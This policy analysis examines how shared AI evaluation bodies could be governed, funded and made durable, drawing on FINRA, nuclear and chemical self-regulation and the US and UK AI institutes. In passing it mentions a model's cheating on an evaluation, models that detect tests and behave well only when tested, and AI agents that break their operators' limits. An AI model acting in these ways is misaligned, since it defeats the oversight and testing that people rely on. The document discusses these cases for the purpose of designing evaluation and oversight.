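In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through its fast procedure until the SEC had reviewed the case. The court did not decide the larger constitutional questions, as Morgan Lewis' *DC Circuit Sidesteps Questions Around FINRA's Constitutionality* (2024) explains. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine Securities' appeal on 2 June 2025. FINRA proposed a rule change the same day to give firms time to seek SEC review, according to Cahill's *Supreme Court Declines to Review Alpine Securities Challenge* (2025).

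Judge Beryl Howell dismissed Alpine's suit against FINRA on 23 April 2026. She decided seven of the eight claims in FINRA's favour and found that she had no jurisdiction over the eighth. In her view, FINRA is a private organisation whose powers are lawful because it is subordinate to the SEC. Alpine's lawyer said the firm would appeal, according to Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*.

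Other judges have been less comfortable. In *Smith v. SEC*, also decided in 2026, a different appeals court upheld FINRA's power over the owner of a brokerage who had never registered with it. But InvestmentNews' *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts* (2026) reports that the majority said he "may well have been entitled" to a jury trial, though he had raised the claim too late. *Justices Urged To Hear Case Targeting FINRA Enforcement* (Corso, 2026) reports that a penalised broker asked the Supreme Court in October to hear a challenge to FINRA's in-house fines.

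FINRA's legal position requires it to be private enough that the Constitution's rules for government don't apply to it, but supervised enough to use delegated power. In FINRA's *Order Denying Respondent's Motion to Dismiss on Constitutional Grounds* (2026), one of its hearing officers relied on its private status to refuse a broker a jury trial. The officer also noted that the SEC has no role in a disciplinary case unless the case eventually leads to a petition for SEC review. Opponents cite this limit on the SEC's role as proof that nobody supervises FINRA while it investigates and punishes people.

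A private AI body that could keep a model off the US market would invite similar lawsuits. It would face less legal risk if it recommended a decision and a federal agency made it. But the agency would need staff who understood the recommendation, or it would just approve whatever the body recommended. The Cato Institute suggests that Congress set fixed deadlines for the agency's review and decide in advance whether a developer may release a model with interim safeguards during an appeal.

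### Who can check the checkers

This need for expert staff means that Weil's objection to competing licensed private evaluators also applies to a shared body. Weil argued that a government able to police such evaluators, and to withstand pressure from powerful companies, would have little reason to outsource the work.

Governments and developers can keep control of the body partly because checking its evaluations takes fewer people than running them. If evaluating 15 models a year takes 54 to 525 full-time staff, as the estimates collected by Stein and colleagues imply, retesting three of them takes 11 to 105. Checking can also take less skill. An official who could not have found a way around a safeguard can often confirm that the method works by following the evaluator's instructions. A supervisor can also plant known faults and compare the test logs with the agreed plan.

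These shortcuts fail for some of the most important results. A report that found no problems gives no steps to repeat, so checking whether the body missed something means searching again, with the same skill as the first search. Settling disputes about interpretation also takes expertise. An official who didn't understand why GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating mattered could not have judged how METR scored it. Planted faults show little unless they resemble natural ones, and making convincing ones takes expertise too. Retesting also fails if the model detects tests and behaves well in all of them.

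Weil's objection is therefore strong against a body that certifies models as safe and much weaker against one that looks for faults. A government that wants certification would need at least a small team of experts as skilled as the body's own. But skill would not be enough. The FAA's specialists objected to the rudder design, and their managers overruled them. The government's experts would also need the right to publish a disagreement, or at least to put it directly to whoever makes the final decision.

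### Separating the functions

A Council on Foreign Relations proposal would separate three functions, each with its own structure and finances, to limit what any one organisation can get wrong. One organisation would write the specifications that define "safe" and "tested", using no money from AI companies. Developers would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through an engineering body such as MLCommons, so that different evaluators' results were comparable. Public-interest institutions would run the evaluations. For example, the RAND Corporation's experience with classified research could complement the Center for Democracy & Technology's knowledge of civil rights. Any agreement with a developer would tie several years of funding to access to its models, including those it uses only internally, so that the developer could not quietly withdraw the money or the access.

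Under this plan, a developer that influenced the testing tools would still not control the pass mark, and an evaluator that fell behind could not lower the standard to hide it. The main drawback is the need for coordination. Information about MCAS was scattered among groups that each saw part of the problem, and three organisations could repeat that failure unless one of them had a duty to gather all the information. They could also blame one another after an accident.

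The Cato Institute would divide the work by type of risk. One private body would evaluate cyber risks under the federal cybersecurity agency and another would evaluate biological risks under the health department, while CAISI set common thresholds. Decisions to fine a developer or block a model would stay with the government or take effect only after a prompt independent review. Dividing the work this way would put each body under officials who already know the subject. But a single frontier model can pose all of these risks, so its developer would have to deal with several bodies for each release, losing much of the efficiency of a single hub. No existing department is clearly suited to oversee evaluations of deception by the model itself.

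Dividing the work by function suits a shared body better, provided that someone other than the developers pays for the specifications. Governments should be able to afford this. If the work cost the $24.6 million that the Institute for Progress estimated for CAISI's evaluations and standards, six governments splitting the bill equally would each pay about $4 million.

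## What makes such bodies last

Six governments could probably find $4 million each for one year, but a shared body needs them to keep paying through elections, disputes and test results that embarrass one of them. It also has to stay useful, which funding doesn't guarantee, because an organisation can hold meetings and publish annual reports long after anyone acts on its work. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva has United Nations funding and meets every year, but it produced no treaty for more than 25 years after its talks on banning nuclear tests ended in 1996. An AI evaluation body that kept running without being useful could do more harm than one that had closed, since people would assume that somebody was testing the models.

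### How often international organisations die

Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counted 561 international organisations that governments founded between 1815 and 2005, and found that 218 of them, or 39%, no longer existed by 2015. Political scientists had long assumed that such organisations rarely disappear. Almost half of the 218 had merged with another organisation or passed their work to a successor, and about a fifth had stopped meeting. Only 47 of the 561, about 8%, disappeared within ten years of their founding. The AI institutes are all much younger than ten years, so their survival so far is weak evidence that they were designed well.

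Organisations ended most often around the two world wars, decolonisation and the close of the Cold War. Those open to the whole world lasted longer than regional ones, and those with many members or a broad remit lasted longer than small or narrow ones. Technical and scientific organisations ended less often than economic ones, and security organisations were the most likely to end without a successor. An AI evaluation body would use technical methods but deal with national security, so it is hard to say which record applies to it.

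Many bodies that survive achieve little. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, Gray (2018) studied 70 organisations that were meant to promote free trade among their members. She checked whether each one still met, and whether its members traded at least as much as their economies' sizes and the distance between them would predict. About 52% were alive by both measures and 10% were dead. Nearly 38% were "zombies", which kept meeting although their members traded less than predicted.

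Trade is a rough measure of an organisation's success, because members may trade too little for reasons that no secretariat could fix. An organisation can also become useful for something else. The Economic Community of West African States did little for trade but became an effective peacekeeper.

Gray attributes the difference between living organisations and zombies mainly to the quality of their staff and the staff's freedom to act. Her example is the Caribbean Community, whose secretariat is in Georgetown, Guyana. The city was fairly prosperous when the members chose it, but it became poor and violent. A report for the organisation found that senior posts were hard to fill and that young recruits stayed just long enough to improve their CVs. An AI body that pays civil-service salaries could have the same trouble hiring and keeping engineers who can double their income elsewhere.

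An international organisation can survive a long period of little activity. The Arab Maghreb Union, for example, met in full in 2012 for the first time in 18 years. Gray (2026), in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, argues that an organisation that merely keeps meeting can preserve its legal authority and institutional memory until politics change. An AI evaluator would benefit less from surviving this way, because its tests would be out of date within months.

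The best evidence on what helps organisations survive comes from *Institutional design for a post-liberal order* (Debre and Dijkstra, 2020), which tracks a sample of 150 organisations from 1815 to 2014. Of these, 89 survived, 36 died, 16 were replaced and 9 became part of another organisation. In any given year, organisations with more than 50 staff had an estimated tenth to a quarter of smaller ones' risk of dying, depending on the period and the other factors included in the calculation. Flexible treaties, which are meant to help organisations cope with shocks, made no clear difference.

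Staff may protect an organisation by finding compromises or new sources of money. But governments also give more staff to organisations they already want to keep, and Debre and Dijkstra do not claim to separate the two explanations. Their data may also exaggerate the effect. They had exact staff numbers for only 100 of the 150 organisations, and most of the missing numbers were for organisations that had failed. They counted an organisation as small if the literature gave no sign of a sizeable staff.

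Only four large organisations in the sample died. The Rhineland Commission closed because of German rearmament, the League of Nations because of the Second World War, and Comecon, the Soviet bloc's economic organisation, because of the end of the Cold War. The fourth, the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics, advised governments on computing and is by far the closest of the four to an AI evaluation body. It closed because its field changed quickly and UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, competed with it. Size makes closure less likely but does not rule it out. *The Death of Major International Organizations* identifies 21 deaths of major organisations since 1815.

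Organisations that answer to one government, such as CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute, also risk being closed for political reasons. The political scientist David Lewis found in 2002 that 62% of the US federal agencies created since 1946 had closed by 1997, and that the risk rose when an agency's opponents came to power.

### When a member would rather leave

The earlier example of a developer's promise compared one temptation with one penalty. But membership of a shared body brings benefits every year, so a member that cheats loses all future benefits.

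Suppose a member gains *v* each year that it stays, through cheaper tests, useful warnings and public trust. It can also gain an extra *g* once by breaking the rules, for instance by releasing a model that failed, but the other members then exclude it for good. Its discount factor, *d*, is how much a benefit next year is worth to it today. The years it would lose are worth *vd* + *vd*² + *vd*³ and so on, which adds up to *vd*/(1 − *d*). The member therefore stays if

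*g* ≤ *vd*/(1 − *d*).

If *v* is 2, a patient member with a *d* of 0.9 resists any temptation up to 18, while a less patient member with a *d* of 0.5 gives in to anything above 2.

The discount factor also reflects the chance that membership will still be worth something next year. Suppose a developer with a *d* of 0.9 comes to believe there is a 40% chance each year that some company will take a lead nobody can close, making membership worthless. Its *d* falls to 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, and the limit on *g* falls from 18 to about 2.3. The belief also raises *g*, because releasing a model early might now win the whole market instead of a few months' sales, so it could break up the body even if it is false.

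An alternative to membership also lowers the limit. A member excluded for cheating would lose only *v* − *w* a year if it could get *w* a year from another evaluator.

| Member's situation (*v* = 2) | *d* | Largest *g* it will resist |
|---|---|---|
| Patient, with no alternative | 0.9 | 18 |
| Impatient, with no alternative | 0.5 | 2 |
| Patient, but expects a 40% chance each year of a decisive lead | 0.54 | 2.3 |
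| Patient, with an alternative worth 1.5 a year | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Patient, but expects to be let back in after two years | 0.9 | 3.4 |

An AI body would struggle to use the threat of exclusion against the developer of the most capable model, because the other members would badly want that developer back. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* finds that an organisation is more likely to die when a larger share of its members leave. But departures by a region's dominant power are associated with survival, and many of these countries return, often after reforms. This suggests that a powerful member can leave, bargain and come back on better terms, so the threat of exclusion restrains it less than it restrains a small member.

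A body that forbids nothing its members want to do satisfies the condition at any *d*, because *g* is zero and nobody has a reason to cheat. That would explain why so many organisations survive as zombies, and it gives founders reason to be suspicious of a body that every developer is happy to join.

### Nuclear operators and chemical companies

The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979 frightened the owners of every other American nuclear plant. By the end of the year they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every US nuclear plant operator joined. Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because the companies believed that another serious accident at any plant could close every plant.

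About every two years, an INPO team that includes staff from other companies' plants inspects each plant and rates it from 1 (best) to 5. The ratings aren't public, but Rees describes how chief executives learned of each other's results at a yearly meeting, which embarrassed those whose plants rated worst. Poor ratings could also cost a company money, because the mutual insurer that the companies own requires them to belong to INPO and has taken the ratings into account when setting premiums.

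Even so, INPO sometimes needed a regulator. It had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators slept on duty in the control room. INPO's opinion carried far more weight once the plant was earning nothing. INPO told the owner that its plans to fix the problems were inadequate, and the company's two most senior executives left in 1988.

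The typical American plant had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than two by the early 1990s. The commission tightened its own rules over the same period, so nobody can say how much of the improvement was due to INPO. INPO's reviewers and the commission's inspectors both missed damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten a hole through most of the thickness of the reactor's steel lid.

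INPO had nearly ideal members. A nuclear plant runs for 40 years or more, so *d* was high. Most of the companies were also local monopolies when they founded INPO. They could share their mistakes without losing customers to each other, and skimping on safety saved them only a modest amount. AI developers, by contrast, compete for the same customers and replace their models within months.

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme began in 1988 with a similar motive, but without INPO's inspections. King and Lenox found that the programme's members cut pollution more slowly than other companies. They studied about 3,600 plants belonging to some 1,500 companies, using emissions that the plants reported to the government between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same industry. They also found that companies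 that polluted more were more likely to join.

King and Lenox could not assign companies to the programme at random, so members' pollution might have been harder to cut than other companies'. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to correct for which companies joined, and their result was still unfavourable to the programme. But in another study, they found that the programme cut the chance of an accident at members' plants by roughly two-thirds. Companies may have worked harder on accidents because explosions make the news more often than slow leaks.

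Michael Barnett and Andrew King found in 2008 that an accident at one chemical company lowered the share prices of others, and that this effect shrank after the industry created the Responsible Care programme. The programme therefore benefited its members even if their pollution didn't improve, which helps explain why it still exists. Since the mid-2000s, American members have had to hire outside auditors to certify their management systems. The pollution studies mostly cover earlier years, so they are evidence about self-regulation without outside checks rather than about the programme today.

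Expulsion seems to matter too. Michael Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four industry programmes in 2003 and found that Responsible Care had attracted the worst polluters, while the forestry industry's programme, which expelled companies that ignored its rules, had not.

### The American and British institutes

The US Commerce Department announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, two days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Congress had not passed a law to create it. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and the institute's first director left the next month. In June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and redirected it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, assess foreign models, and resist foreign rules that the administration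 considered burdensome. It stayed in NIST and continued to work with OpenAI and Anthropic.

The American centre got its third name in 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, an executive order now requires agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications. The zombie organisations in Gray's study also changed names often, and one attempt at cooperation in Central Asia took five forms in about twenty years. But those organisations usually renamed themselves in the hope of a fresh start, while politicians chose the American centre's new names.

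The centre was still producing some work in late 2026. On 16 October, it joined the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency in publishing ten voluntary practices for developers whose AI agents get out of control during training or testing. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the document defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent, without instruction from its operator or an attacker, does something significant that breaks the operator's limits. It also defines a near miss. An office that collects confidential reports would need both definitions.

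But the centre's main job is to test models, and because it no longer publishes its findings, outsiders can't tell whether it has stopped testing or only stopped reporting. If officials still read the results and act on them, the centre is still functioning, but outsiders can't confirm this.

Congress could make the centre more secure. The Democrats will have at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Funding bills normally need 60 votes in the Senate, so the Democrats would need some Republican support to raise the centre's budget, and Trump could still veto the bill. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, which would have the Commerce Department license private evaluators. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes by the end of November, so the bill may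 lose the bipartisan support that would have helped it outlast the next change of power.

In November 2023, Rishi Sunak's Conservative government turned a taskforce it had set up earlier that year with £100 million into Britain's AI Safety Institute. The institute has since survived a change of governing party and two changes of prime minister. In February 2025 it became the AI Security Institute, with more emphasis on crime and national security. Its staff of well over 50 would put it in the safer group in Debre and Dijkstra's study, although a department of one government may not behave like an international organisation.

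No law establishes the institute either. In 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said he would legislate to make developers' testing promises binding and make the institute independent of his department. It still has no powers over developers, who can refuse to give it a model, and a minister can close it or change its mission without asking Parliament. The institute is protected because successive governments have found it useful and developers fix the faults it finds. Both of these could change quickly, for example if it published a damaging report on a company that the government hoped would build data centres in Britain.

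### The network and the Frontier Model Forum

Ten governments and the European Union agreed in Seoul in May 2024 to work together on AI safety science. The United States chaired the first meeting of the international network of institutes, in San Francisco that November. It helped lead the first of the network's three joint tests and took part in the second, but not the third, which was in July 2025.

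The American centre's absence from that exercise looks like a withdrawal from joint testing, but Adan and colleagues still count it among the network's ten member institutes. The published records don't explain the absence. In late 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator. Adan and colleagues found no joint exercise published after the July 2025 one.

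By the standard Gray applied to trade organisations, the network may be turning into a "zombie", because it still has members and a coordinator but has not published any tests recently. It has no founding treaty or secretariat, so researchers who count dead organisations would not have included it. Such an informal network costs little to maintain and is easy to revive, but members can easily neglect it because no staff lose their jobs if cooperation stops.

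The Frontier Model Forum has been easier to sustain. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. It set up a fund of more than $10 million for safety research and arranged for its members to exchange useful information about threats and vulnerabilities. It publishes no verdicts on their models and imposes no penalties. In the participation condition, *v* is small for its members, but they would also gain almost nothing by cheating, so they have little reason to leave.

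The forum's survival is therefore little evidence of whether a stricter body would last. Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) argues that safety claims still rely entirely on tests by the companies themselves or by assessors they choose. "Entirely" is too strong, since the British institute also tests models, but after three years of the forum, companies still choose most of the evaluators. When Google, OpenAI and Anthropic wanted common standards in 2026, they planned a new organisation, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, instead of giving the job to the forum they already had. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that governments, too, frequently prefer creating an organisation to reforming an old one.

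### Four conditions for lasting

These histories suggest four conditions that help a body last while still requiring something of its members. None is enough alone.

For a shared body to last, leaving it must have serious consequences. A company that left INPO would lose its insurance, and a broker that leaves FINRA has to leave the business. But developers can leave any of the present AI bodies and carry on selling their models. Comecon shows the danger of relying on one government to impose the consequences. Its Eastern European members could not safely leave while the Soviet Union was prepared to use force to keep them in its bloc. Once it no longer was, they had little reason to stay, and the organisation dissolved in 1991. If the US government alone made it hard to leave an AI body, one election could end that. Developers would find it harder to leave if insurers, large customers and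 several governments all asked for the body's results.

Such a body should also be set up so that one member's failure hurts the others, which gives each a reason to watch the rest. This was not enough to keep the US accounting profession's Public Oversight Board going. From 1977 the board supervised a system in which large accounting firms reviewed each other's work, and a scandal at one firm damaged them all. In 2000 the profession's association refused to pay for some of the board's investigations. Weeks after Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, Deloitte published a favourable review of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. The board voted in January 2002 to dissolve itself, and Congress replaced it with a public regulator.

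Shared losses help to explain this failure. If a disaster causes 100 units of losses and five firms share them equally, the firm at fault bears only 20. Each firm wants the others to be careful but has too little reason to be careful itself, and a firm that reviews a rival harshly can expect the same treatment next year. Musk has suggested that AI developers review each other's models, which would put them in much the same position. Independent reviewers would prevent firms from trading lenient reviews, and a heavier penalty for the firm at fault would make it bear more of the damage.

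An evaluation body needs funding that continues after it reports an unwelcome finding. The cases here suggest that the number of funders matters more than any one funder's promise. UNESCO survived losing more than a fifth of its budget when the United States stopped paying in 2011. When the United States cut off funding to the UN agency for Palestinian refugees in 2018, the agency kept going by persuading other governments to give more, as Debre and Dijkstra recount. The American and British AI institutes each depend on one treasury, so they could not make up a loss this way. But secure funding also keeps useless organisations alive. The Conference on Disarmament has never had to produce a treaty to get its budget. An AI body's funders should therefore review its work every few years, on a fixed schedule they can't bring forward after an unwelcome finding.

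Finally, the body should do something that members can't easily do for themselves. INPO could compare every American nuclear plant, which no single company could do. An AI body could compare every developer's unreleased models. The task also has to stay hard to do without the body. The Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics lost its purpose partly because governments could get help with computing elsewhere.

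Even a difficult task may not protect a body if the people who control its budget are willing to go without the work. The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment by law in 1972 to explain science and technology to its members. The office had well over 100 staff and a governing board split equally between the parties, and Congress had no cheap substitute for it. A new Republican majority stopped its funding in 1995, saving about $20 million a year. The law is still in force, but the office has no money or staff.

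Legislators could manage without those reports because the harm from uninformed decisions is hard to see. The harm from not evaluating AI models may be just as hard to see until a model does something that a test would have caught. Publishing results on a regular schedule gives a body some protection, because outsiders notice when the results stop. It became news when CAISI stopped publishing its findings, partly because it had published them before.
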